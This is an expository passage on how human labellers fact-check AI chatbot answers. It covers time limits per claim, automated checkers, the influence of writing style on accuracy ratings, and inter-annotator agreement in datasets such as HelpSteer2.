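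FActScore also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, states the same assumptions. They suit claims about a birthplace or a job title. They fit the causal claim about Westhaven poorly, because it is open to dispute and matters more than the month of the change.

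The score also ignores omissions. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that was accurate but never explained how she returned to the line of succession. A labeller who checks only the claims in the text would miss the omission.

Each claim also has to make sense outside its original context. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a chatbot that answers a question about George Harrison's first solo album with "he was 25 years old". The claim to check is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives his birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports the claim, but the labeller has to calculate his age from the two dates.

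Newer methods differ in what they extract. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) points out that FActScore's way of extracting claims was specific to biographies. VeriScore, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2024, extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them. Song and colleagues also criticised an earlier relevance filter for removing many verifiable claims. ElementCheck keeps whole sentences as its unit. Finer checking improves quality but takes more time and computing power, both of which grow quickly with the length of the text.

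### Twelve seconds per claim

Human labellers face the same trade-off. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian report in which a GlobalLogic rater says her time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. She had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each.

Suppose a task contains two such responses. Assume that reading them takes 4 minutes, entering the ratings takes 1 minute, and there is one claim to check for every 20 words:

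- Claims: 1,000 words / 20 = 50
- Time for checking: 15 − 4 − 1 = 10 minutes, or 600 seconds
- Time per claim: 600 / 50 = 12 seconds

That is enough time to type a query and glance at the first result. Under the old 30-minute limit, the same assumptions would allow 30 seconds per claim.

The time available for each claim depends heavily on how many claims the responses contain. FActScore's biographies contained about one atomic claim for every four words. At that rate, the two responses would contain 250 claims, leaving 2.4 seconds for each. *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) treated each sentence as one claim, or about one claim for every 26 words, which would allow about 16 seconds for each.

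Actual checks usually take much longer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited people through the research platform Prolific to check individual sentences from Gemini's answers. Without AI help, these raters completed 25.2 ratings an hour, or one every 143 seconds. Rashkin and colleagues' labellers were given the source and didn't have to search, but they still took an average of 73 seconds to judge a short chatbot answer, even after thousands of such tasks. A news summary took them 264 seconds.

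FActScore's checkers seem to have been much faster. Min and colleagues paid them $15 to $25 an hour, and each biography cost about $4. If the $4 was all wages, a biography took 10 to 16 minutes, or roughly 17 to 28 seconds per claim. But some claims were trivial, such as the claim that a certain programme is a TV show. The claims in a biography also all concerned one person, and a single Wikipedia page could often settle most of them. A labeller can save time by grouping claims that one source is likely to cover.

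For responses on varied subjects, 143 seconds per claim is probably the more realistic figure. At that rate, a labeller could check about four of the 50 claims in ten minutes. Checking all 50 would take about two hours and cost $32 at GlobalLogic's starting wage of $16 an hour for generalists, compared with $4 for the 15-minute task.

### Which claims should come first?

If one of the 50 claims is false and the labeller checks four at random, the chance of finding it is only 8%. It makes more sense to first check the claims on which the two responses contradict each other, because at least one response must be wrong. This is how the labeller in the ibuprofen example found the dangerous advice. But comparing the responses won't reveal a mistake they share, which is a real possibility when the same model wrote both.

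Labellers next check claims that could hurt the user or change the rating if they were false. For someone using the Westhaven answer to decide whether to support a lower speed limit, the claim about its effect on injuries matters more than the exact month.

A claim's subject and position can also help labellers decide what to check first. In FActScore's test of generated biographies, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems were also less accurate later in their biographies. Current models will have different error rates, but a labeller with little time left can still reasonably check an obscure name near the end before a famous one in the first line.

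Labellers can leave some claims to check later. In ExpertQA, specialists judged that about 17% to 22% of claims didn't need a citation. They also considered 30% to 40% less than very relevant to the question, including some that only restated it.

### Searching and reaching a verdict

The wording of a search can favour one answer. A search for "20 mph limit cut injuries Westhaven" will tend to find pages that credit the limit, while "Westhaven road injuries 2021 2023" is more likely to find the injury figures. The labeller should then trace the claim to its origin, because ten news articles based on one press release count as one source.

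Labellers can also resolve contradictions within a source by following its citations. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page whose text said that the film *Kick* had won its director several debut awards, while a table listed only one. The text cited a news article that didn't support the claim of several awards.

If the search finds nothing, the labeller should usually mark the claim as unresolved. In a fact-checking experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), one participant had to judge the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. The evidence supplied named several tours but did not support a total of eleven. The participant noticed only a couple of tours and found nothing about eleven, but marked the claim as true anyway.

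Missing evidence can count against a claim if a good source would be expected to include it. For example, Perplexity wrote that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but her Wikipedia page didn't mention the film and the film's page didn't mention her. In a sample of 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity, 23% were errors of this kind, which a checker can find only by reading a whole page.

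Even so, a claim can be true without support from Wikipedia. Min and colleagues checked 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people against the wider web and found support for three.

Rating forms should therefore have separate options for false and unsupported claims. Jain and colleagues' form did, and it also had options for "disputed" and "can't confidently assess". But in their analysis, they counted "unsupported" and "disputed" as inaccurate, and "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. Labellers scored this way would have a reason to guess, and one who marked the Westhaven claim as disputed would get the same credit as one who called it false.

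People agree well when the text is factual and the source is fixed. In FActScore, two checkers separately checked a tenth of the material and agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system. They agreed on 90% of claims for ChatGPT, which gives a kappa of about 0.82 if both checkers used the three labels in the same proportions as in the full results.

Min and colleagues attribute about 70% of the remaining disagreements to debatable claims and 21% to mistakes. In one case, Gerhard Fischer was listed as an inventor in the title of his Wikipedia page, but according to the page, someone else had invented the metal detector decades before his patent.

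### Is a claim true, or only supported?

Factuality is whether a claim is true, and groundedness is whether the cited or supplied source supports it. In the article that Casilli reproduces, one GlobalLogic worker explained the two criteria as "is it true?" and "does it cite accurate sources?" The second question is incomplete, because an accurate source may be unrelated to the claim.

Two more invented sentences about Westhaven show how the criteria can diverge:

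| Claim | Cited source | Factual? | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Westhaven lowered its limit in March 2022" | A council page about parking charges | Yes | No |
| "Injuries fell by 50% from 2021 to 2023" | A newspaper that misprinted 30% as 50% | No | Yes |

A labeller who checks only whether the citation matches would accept the second claim and reject the first. Both checks are necessary when a chatbot gives sources.

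Rashkin and colleagues designed a test that checks only whether a claim is grounded in its source. The labeller puts "according to" and the name of the source in front of the claim, then judges whether the resulting sentence is accurate. "According to the newspaper, injuries fell by 50%" passes if the newspaper reported that drop. The researchers deliberately left the source's reliability for a separate evaluation.

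Nine full-time labellers in Hyderabad applied the test, with five judging each item. They first saw the AI-written text without its source and judged whether they could understand it. If they could, they saw the source and decided whether it supported everything in the text. Hiding the source at first made labellers stricter, because they couldn't use it to work out what an unclear "he" or "it" referred to.

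The labellers agreed fairly well with one another on whether the source supported the text, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.69 and 0.79 across four datasets. They agreed less with two of the researchers (0.61 for news summaries and 0.54 for chatbot answers) and were usually more lenient. For example, they accepted a claim about John Mayer based on a passage that referred only to "mayer". Their agreement with the researchers on whether the news summaries were understandable was no better than chance (−0.04).

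By the same test, the source article fully supported only 54.1% of summaries written by journalists. The other summaries could still be true, because a journalist may know facts that aren't in the article. The test also fails a whole summary for one unsupported detail, whereas FActScore would give credit for the rest.

ExpertQA recruited 484 people with training and at least three years' experience in one of 32 fields. These specialists wrote questions from their own work and evaluated 2,177 AI answers to them. For every sentence in an answer, they gave separate ratings for whether it was true, whether the cited evidence supported it and whether the source was reliable.

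In many fields, the specialists considered more than 85% of claims probably or definitely correct, but the citations were often worse. The cited evidence did not fully support about 35% of medical claims and 31% of legal claims. The specialists did not rate the source as fully reliable for about 51% of medical claims, and one answer about breast cancer relied on a blog comment.

GPT-4 without web search was especially misleading because it cited plausible websites, such as nasa.gov for astronomy, but the pages were usually unrelated to the claim. A labeller therefore cannot rely on the web address and has to open the page and find the passage that supports the claim.

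The specialists' ratings have limits too. Specialists marked only just over half of claims as "definitely correct", perhaps because they had little time to be sure. ExpertQA doesn't measure how often two specialists would agree on the same claim, but the researchers checked samples in engineering and medicine and agreed with more than 85% of the ratings on most criteria.

### How well does software check facts?

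Because human checking is slow, Min and colleagues also built an automated version of FActScore. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether they support each claim. They report an error rate below 2%, which is the gap between the automated and human scores for a whole system. The share of individual claims that the software misjudges can be higher, because wrongly accepting one claim and wrongly rejecting another cancel out in the total.

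For ChatGPT's biographies, one version of the software came within 0.4 points of the human score, but its F1 score for identifying unsupported claims was only 70.5%. F1 is high only if the software finds most unsupported claims and raises few false alarms. A method can therefore be good at comparing chatbots but unreliable for correcting a particular answer.

When Malaviya and colleagues adapted the method to ExpertQA and gave it Google search results, it missed most of the false claims. Its F1 score was 0.915 for true claims but 0.119 for false ones.

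Those tests used models from 2023, and automated checkers have improved since. Jain and colleagues' system splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations and gives a verdict. It repeats this 50 times and takes the most common answer. On 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, it matched high-quality human labels 87.7% of the time. The Prolific raters, who had passed a general competency filter but were not chosen for fact-checking, matched them 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

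People still did better on the hardest cases, the 280 sentences for which no more than 62% of the system's repeated answers agreed. The human majority was right on 71.3% of these, and the system on 60.5%. Using human verdicts for these sentences and the system's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

### Should labellers search or ask a model?

Si and colleagues split 80 people into five groups of 16 to test different kinds of help with fact-checking. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, that had been written to fool fact-checkers. One group saw no evidence. The other four saw either ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT, both the passages and the explanation, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim.

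| Help given | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The columns divide the claims by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right answer, including for groups that didn't see it. Overall, people were right 59% of the time with no evidence, 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. They took an average of 1.01 minutes per claim with explanations, compared with 2.53 with passages.

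Although the averages were similar, people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people with no evidence, and worse than chance. Many said the explanation looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the subject. Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself.

ChatGPT's explanations were right for 78% of the claims. If people's accuracy in each column stayed the same, explanations would give better overall results than passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. A stronger model could therefore make explanations look much better overall. But labellers are employed to catch the model's mistakes, and explanations did the most harm on the claims the model got wrong.

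People who saw the passages as well as the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, and when the explanation was wrong, they were still less accurate than people who saw only the passages. The groups were small, so modest differences in the table could be due to chance, but the drop to 35% was statistically significant.

Jain and colleagues later tested nine kinds of AI help on the sentences their system was least sure about. Showing people search results and selected quotations, without the system's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind that significantly improved average accuracy. It raised accuracy on the 280 hardest sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the system's own verdict was right, people with this evidence scored 79.3% and people without help scored 71.3%. When the verdict was wrong, the scores were 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance.

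Adding the system's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to as much as 86% when the system was right but significantly lowered it when the system was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. The researchers then collected more ratings from people who had seen only the evidence. Using these raters' majority verdict for the hardest sentences brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3%.

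The benefit disappeared as the raters gained experience. In a later round, people without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer improved raters' results on the hardest sentences, and showing the system's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made their results worse. Practice may not be the only reason for the higher accuracy, as raters may also have been checking more carefully. Across the four groups in that round, they averaged 13 ratings an hour, about half the original rate.

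Two studies of newer AI help had mixed results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. One form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but produced no significant gain when it was wrong. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against someone who hadn't responded. They followed some of the AI's bad advice but caught most of its mistakes, and the gains from its good advice outweighed the losses from the bad. Mistakes may be easier to spot when checking against a list of legal requirements than when judging an open-ended answer.

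Labellers are therefore safest using AI to find sources, then reading the relevant passages themselves and reaching a verdict before they look at the model's. GlobalLogic advised its raters to ask Gemini, which is the riskier kind of help. Yet even reading an explanation took people in Si's experiment about a minute per claim, five times as long as the 15-minute task allows for each one.

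## Does good style hide factual errors from labellers?

A labeller with twelve seconds per claim can't check most of them, so how an answer sounds will affect how accurate it seems. This is an example of the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality, or of the whole, changes their score for another quality. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes it as a known problem when people code documents for research. In the ibuprofen example, a labeller touched by response A's sympathy might give its medical claim a 3 instead of a 1. The reverse can also happen, if B's coldness makes its correct warning seem doubtful.

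### How can an experiment isolate it?

The same answers may score well on both tone and facts because a careful writer can be both pleasant and accurate, so the overlap doesn't prove a halo effect. To test for one, an experimenter has to hold the facts fixed and vary only the style.

Suppose an experimenter writes A's false claim about ibuprofen in both fluent and clumsy English, then randomly assigns each labeller to read one version. If 60% of those who read the clumsy version mark the claim as false, but only 40% of those who read the fluent one do, fluency has cut detection by 20 percentage points. The experimenter should repeat the test with a true claim. If fluency also makes labellers 20 points less likely to reject that claim, it has made them more lenient in general rather than worse at telling true from false.

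Confidence is harder to vary in this way, because changing it also changes the claim. "Ibuprofen might be fine with a blood thinner, but I'm not sure" is less wrong than "Ibuprofen is fine with a blood thinner."

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues changed only the source label on a text. People trusted the text more when it was labelled as human-written, and eye-tracking showed that they relied heavily on the label. The experiment shows that people's trust in a text can change when its facts stay the same, though it tested the effect of stated authorship, not style.

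### Assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether labellers miss more errors in confident writing. They used five language models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to write in one of four styles: cautious and uncertain, assertive and knowledgeable, simple enough for a child, or complex and technical. A fifth set of outputs had no style instruction.

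This produced 1,500 outputs. The labellers were native English speakers from Prolific with a 100% approval rating on earlier tasks. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, a second checked for factual errors and six other faults, and a third rated how assertive and complex the outputs were. The researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

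| Style | Labellers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Labellers marked the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, but the researchers found about twice as many in those as in the cautious ones. If the researchers' sample was typical and every error the labellers marked was real, labellers caught about 9% of the faulty assertive outputs, 21% of those with no style instruction and 57% of the cautious ones. They were also worse at noticing when an assertive output misrepresented the user's request. Complexity made little difference to how many factual errors they reported.

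The experiment did not keep the facts the same across styles, however. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which gave labellers less to check. The assertive outputs may also have contained subtler mistakes. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per style, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three outputs. They also knew what they were testing for and may have recognised the styles. Even so, labellers reported fewer errors in the style where the researchers found more, which suggests that something besides the facts influenced the labellers' judgements.

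An earlier experiment in the same paper, on 900 outputs, came closer to separating the criteria. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed labellers a response that the model had written for a different prompt. Moving a response doesn't make its facts wrong, and under the instructions, correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality. Yet labellers reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced responses. They didn't report more repetition, so they weren't simply marking everything down. Some may have treated a summary of the wrong article as a false statement about the right one, but that wouldn't explain the extra contradictions.

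### Wrong, short or ungrammatical?

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge answers with deliberate faults. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

This ranking is worrying for a developer who wants accurate answers, but it doesn't show that good style hid the errors. A judge could have noticed a wrong date and thought it less serious than half an answer. The ranking also depends on how severe the researchers made each flaw, since ten misspelt words are worse than one. To find out whether judges missed the errors or forgave them, an experimenter would have to ask them to list the errors they saw.

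Hosking and colleagues found a similar priority in their first experiment, where they used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered a response's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The people who gave the overall scores were not the ones who marked the errors, so this result also can't show whether the scorers overlooked errors or tolerated them.

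### Do people still prefer long answers and lists?

More recent studies have mostly measured which answer people prefer rather than how many errors they catch. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 pairs of answers and had three people judge each pair.

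On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features, with a correlation of −0.12 between a feature and the human choice. They picked the flattering version only about half the time. They liked lists more, about as much as reward models did. In a sample of existing training data, when only one of two answers had a list, labellers chose that one 65.5% of the time.

These results are more encouraging than those from 2023, but the conditions favoured careful judgement. Participants in most of the tests had passed an assessment for AI tasks and had to justify their choices in detail. The exaggerated feature was also easier to notice because little else differed between the answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't plant false claims, so their study can't show whether a tidy list makes an error harder to notice.

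In public votes, longer answers still tend to win. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared answers from two chatbots with web search. In a Bradley-Terry model that included length and other features, the coefficient for length was 0.334 overall but 0.156 for simple factual questions. *SciArena* (2025) reports a length coefficient of 0.141 for researchers comparing answers about scientific literature.

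A longer answer may contain more of what the user needs, so a preference for length isn't necessarily a bias. Hosking and colleagues found that labellers preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem.

Style can also change which chatbot appears best. LMSYS (2024), which ran the public voting site Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), recalculated its ranking with statistical controls for length, headers, bold text and lists. Arena reports that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Those models are now old, and such controls can remove credit for formatting that helped the reader.

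### Citations that look convincing

A citation can make checking a claim seem unnecessary. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the citations in about 800 conversations supported the claims attached to them. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-unit lead would give a 56.8% chance of winning with irrelevant citations and 57.1% with supporting ones.

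The analysis is correlational, and chatbots that add irrelevant citations may be better in other ways. But *OmniScientist* (2025) also found that the number of citations was almost decisive in votes on literature reviews, especially when one response had far more than the other.

Researchers seem to behave differently when they have access to the sources. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons judged by 102 researchers. After controlling for length and content, they found that a response with a one-standard-deviation lead in number of citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one with the same lead in source diversity was 1.8 points more likely to win. In a second set of 169 comparisons, annotators with PhD-level training penalised responses whose in-text citations didn't match the reference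 list.

The difference may come from access to the sources or from expertise, since the Search Arena voters were members of the public. Neither group was a typical pool of paid generalists. Generalists work to a project's time limit, so they may open even fewer links than volunteers who want to know the answer.

### Why would style affect a factual score?

Lack of time is the most obvious explanation. Hosking and colleagues told their error checkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and paid them 60p for each pair of responses. Median pay was just over £13 an hour, which implies they had a little under three minutes to read the prompt and both responses, check each response for seven kinds of error and score its quality. The raters in Jain and colleagues' study took 143 seconds to check a single sentence. Hosking's labellers must have judged many claims by impression, although the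 researchers didn't test whether more time would have reduced the effect of assertiveness.

People also treat fluent, confident writing as a sign of knowledge. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) cites research in which the language and length of an AI's explanation affected people's confidence in it, regardless of its quality. This habit makes sense with human writers, who often hesitate or become vague when they don't know something, but a chatbot can sound just as sure when its facts are wrong.

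A third explanation is that labellers form an overall opinion first and then choose the separate scores to match. Hosking and colleagues suspected this when labellers found false facts in misplaced responses. The order of the questions does seem to matter. Overall scores from people who had first checked for errors were more closely related to almost every type of error than scores from people who hadn't seen the error list. Asking about facts first can therefore make errors count for more in the overall score, although it can't stop labellers from forming an opinion while reading.

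### Does scoring each criterion separately help?

Asking for separate scores doesn't stop style from affecting judgements of accuracy when one person gives all the scores. Hosking's error checkers answered a separate question for each fault and were told to judge each one independently where possible, but they still reported fewer factual errors in assertive outputs. Wu and Aji's proposal to rate each quality separately improved language models' judgements, especially on accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgements.

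Labellers distinguish between some criteria. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) examined existing ratings for several kinds of generated text and found that most pairs of criteria correlated below 0.5. In machine translation, however, fluency and adequacy (how much of the original meaning survives) correlated at 0.69. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) reports a correlation of 0.81 between naturalness and quality. Correlations like these could come from a halo effect, from overlapping definitions or from systems that really were good at both.

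Hiding information from labellers can separate their ratings of style and content better than adding another rating to the form. In the competition described in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), computer systems turned structured data into sentences. Crowd workers rated the sentences for naturalness in a separate task, without seeing the data, so they couldn't mark a sentence down for leaving some of it out.

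To keep style from affecting the factual score, a project would need to hide the style instead. One person could rewrite response A's medical claim as "A person taking a blood thinner can safely take ibuprofen for a day or two", and another could check that sentence without seeing the sympathetic wording around it. A later section discusses using separate labellers for separate criteria.

A project could also define the criteria more precisely. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tells an AI judge in its prompt that a false sentence can still be fluent and that plain or informal prose is not a fault. Guidelines for human labellers could add that a fluent sentence can still be false. This might help, but Hosking's instructions were already fairly clear. Using an AI judge instead isn't a safe solution either, because *Style Wins, Substance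 Loses* (2026) found that writing style swayed such judges too.

### When is style fair evidence?

Labellers who favour well-written answers can argue that style is sometimes evidence of quality, because someone who takes care over a sentence may also have taken care over the facts. Clarity is also part of a good answer, since the frightened daughter could stop reading response B before reaching its warning.

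The argument about clarity is right for an overall verdict. A true warning that the reader misses doesn't protect her, so B should lose marks for putting it last. Those marks should come off its score for flow, because the warning's position doesn't affect its accuracy. If the labeller lowers the score for facts as well, the developer will look for a medical error that isn't there.

Style is evidence of accuracy only if the two go together in the answers being judged. In Hosking's first experiment, labellers marked fewer than 1% of outputs for bad grammar or spelling, but in the second, the researchers found factual errors in about a fifth of the ordinary outputs. Fluency can't show which answers are wrong when nearly all of them are fluent. Complex language was a slightly better guide, since the researchers found fewer errors in the complex outputs than in the simple ones, but greater confidence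 went with more errors. Training on ratings that reward confidence could make it even less informative, which a later section examines.

Even a useful cue is only a substitute for checking the facts. A labeller who has no time to look up a claim has some reason to doubt a vague answer with mismatched references. But once the labeller has found a health service's warning against taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner, A's confident tone is no longer evidence that the combination is safe.

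A factual score should take confidence into account when it changes the claim. Under the annotation rules in *HalluScore* (2026), a wrong answer given with high confidence counts as a hallucination, but a cautious answer doesn't. Annotators must also accept a correct answer that isn't fluent. A labeller following these rules would treat "ibuprofen is fine" as a worse error than "ibuprofen might be fine, but check with a pharmacist". Hosking's labellers, by contrast, reported more errors in cautious answers than in assertive ones.

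## How reliable is one pool across such different judgements?

Researchers usually test one kind of judgement at a time, but a generalist has to switch between several, often while rating a single answer. The subjects also vary. According to the Guardian report that Casilli reproduces, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined GlobalLogic in 2024 and had less than a week of training, worked on topics including health, finance, housing and child development.

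### Agreement on different criteria

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement figures for one pool of generalists on five criteria. The dataset is from NVIDIA and has the same lead author as the later HelpSteer3-Preference. Scale AI supplied about 1,000 labellers in the United States, who rated pairs of answers to prompts spread evenly over roughly 1,000 topics. The labellers had no expertise in programming, so the team removed prompts containing code.

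At least three labellers scored each answer from 0 to 4 on every criterion. The table gives the weighted kappas at three stages of the project and the standard deviation of the published scores, which shows how much the answers varied.

| Criterion | First ratings | After improvements | Published data | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 |
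| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 |

The pool's apparent strength at judging facts and weakness at judging flow may partly reflect how much the scores varied. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every item gets a similar score, and coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4. Ranking the attributes by their first kappas gives almost the same order as ranking them by the standard deviations of their scores.

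The table gives enough information to estimate the size of the disagreements. If labellers use the scale in the same way, the average squared gap between two of them is about (1 − kappa) × 2 × variance. For correctness in the published data, this is 0.207 × 2 × 1.61, or 0.67, so a typical gap is about 0.8 points. For coherence it is 0.572 × 2 × 0.42, or 0.48, so a typical gap is about 0.7 points. (If the standard deviations describe averages of three ratings rather than individual ones, both gaps are about 0.9.) The labellers were therefore probably no further apart on coherence than on correctness, and kappa was lower for coherence because the responses differed less in it.

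The correctness figure also needs caution because labellers gave nearly the same scores for correctness and helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.94. Wang and colleagues suggest that once almost all answers are coherent, accuracy decides which ones are helpful. A halo effect could produce the same correlation. In either case, the 0.793 for correctness doesn't show how often the labellers were right about the facts.

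Between the first two stages, the team clarified some unclear rules, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of the conversation and how to rate helpfulness when the request is vague. This probably helped, but the team also selected which ratings to keep. It collected up to five ratings per answer and kept the three that agreed most. The vendor removed labellers whose ratings consistently differed from other people's. Finally, the team dropped about 10% of the samples, whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points. About half of all ratings were left out of the published set, so the first column is the best guide to how well an ordinary pool agrees.

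### Agreement on different subjects

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement across subjects. Lv and colleagues had AI systems write long research reports and asked people which of two reports on the same question was better. They call the 16 labellers experts, and all had at least a master's degree. But the labellers rotated across questions, so they seem to have worked largely as generalists.

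Three people judged each of 5,651 pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428 overall, ranging from 0.503 for law and regulation to 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If chance agreement was 50% in every subject, two labellers agreed about 75% of the time on law and 67% on the arts, a fairly modest difference.

Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to law and science being easier to verify. That is plausible, but the labellers judged whole reports rather than individual claims. Reviewers and an AI checker had already removed reports with evident factual errors, so labellers can't have agreed on law mainly by spotting obvious mistakes. Paired law reports may instead have differed more in quality than pairs in other fields.

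It is also unclear whether one set of criteria can serve every subject. An AI judge that scored the reports against a general rubric picked the report people preferred only 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. With rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for each question, the figure was 60.8%. The difference might mean that people valued different qualities in different reports, but the evidence for tailored criteria is weak because GPT-5 reached 60.3% without any rubric for the question.

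*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a small check that covered an even wider range. Three PhD students with research interests in computer science compared 300 pairs of answers, sampled from a set that spans 724 undergraduate subjects. Any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the choices, more than the 71.4% in Lv's project.

The students weren't necessarily better judges. The answers they compared came from 65 models of very different sizes, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. Lv and colleagues kept the two best reports for each question, because a model learns less from a pair with an obvious winner.

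None of these three projects varied the mix of tasks, so they can't show whether switching between subjects or criteria makes labellers less reliable. An experiment could randomly assign people from one pool to check only facts, judge only tone or alternate between the two. Everyone would then rate the same test items. If the people who alternated did worse on facts than those who had checked only facts, the mix would be the likely cause.

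### Why can't the kappas be ranked?

It is tempting to compare the 0.793 for correctness in HelpSteer2 with the 0.503 for law and conclude that generalists judge facts better than legal reports. The two figures come from different formulas, and the choice of formula can change the result completely. Suppose two labellers score five answers from 1 to 5:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
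| Labeller X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Labeller Y | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

In an invented set of ratings, two labellers' scores always differ by exactly one point. Ordinary kappa counts only exact matches, so it is −0.25. The weighted kappa used for HelpSteer2 penalises squared distances, so these small differences reduce it less, and it is 0.71.

Percentages don't solve the problem, because the same percentage can correspond to different kappas. Jin's students could choose either answer or declare a tie. If they had used all three options equally often, 78% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.67. If they had never declared a tie and had chosen each answer equally often, the kappa would be 0.56.

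Figures from a single project are safer to compare because the formula and the labellers stay the same. Even then, differences in the material can make the comparison misleading, as they did with coherence.

### How did HelpSteer3-Preference reach 0.89?

HelpSteer3-Preference had the highest agreement of these datasets, with a kappa of 0.89, but Wang and colleagues calculated this after filtering. Labellers chose a number from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero. If the three closest ratings were within the two-point limit described in the first section, the team averaged them and rounded the result.

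Suppose five labellers give the ratings −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2:

- All five: (−2 − 1 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 0.4, which rounds to 0, a tie.
- The closest three: (1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1.67, which rounds to 2, meaning that response 2 is better.

Two of the five preferred response 1, but the filter removes their ratings. The remaining three are only a point apart, so the pair passes the check and raises the reported agreement. The filter also adds the pair to the training data as an example of a clear preference. Wang and colleagues left ties out when training their reward models, so averaging all five ratings would have excluded it.

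Selection can greatly inflate kappa. In an extreme case, five people pass or fail each answer by tossing a coin. At least three of them always agree, so if the project keeps three matching verdicts for each answer, agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, even though the verdicts are random. The effect in HelpSteer3-Preference must have been much smaller, because its scale had six points and some pairs had only three ratings before selection.

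In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured agreement using the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those that had been discarded. They calculated each labeller's preference by subtracting one response's helpfulness score from the other's. Weighted kappa for these preferences was 0.389. In MultiPref, another public dataset, four labellers compared each pair directly, and kappa was only 0.268.

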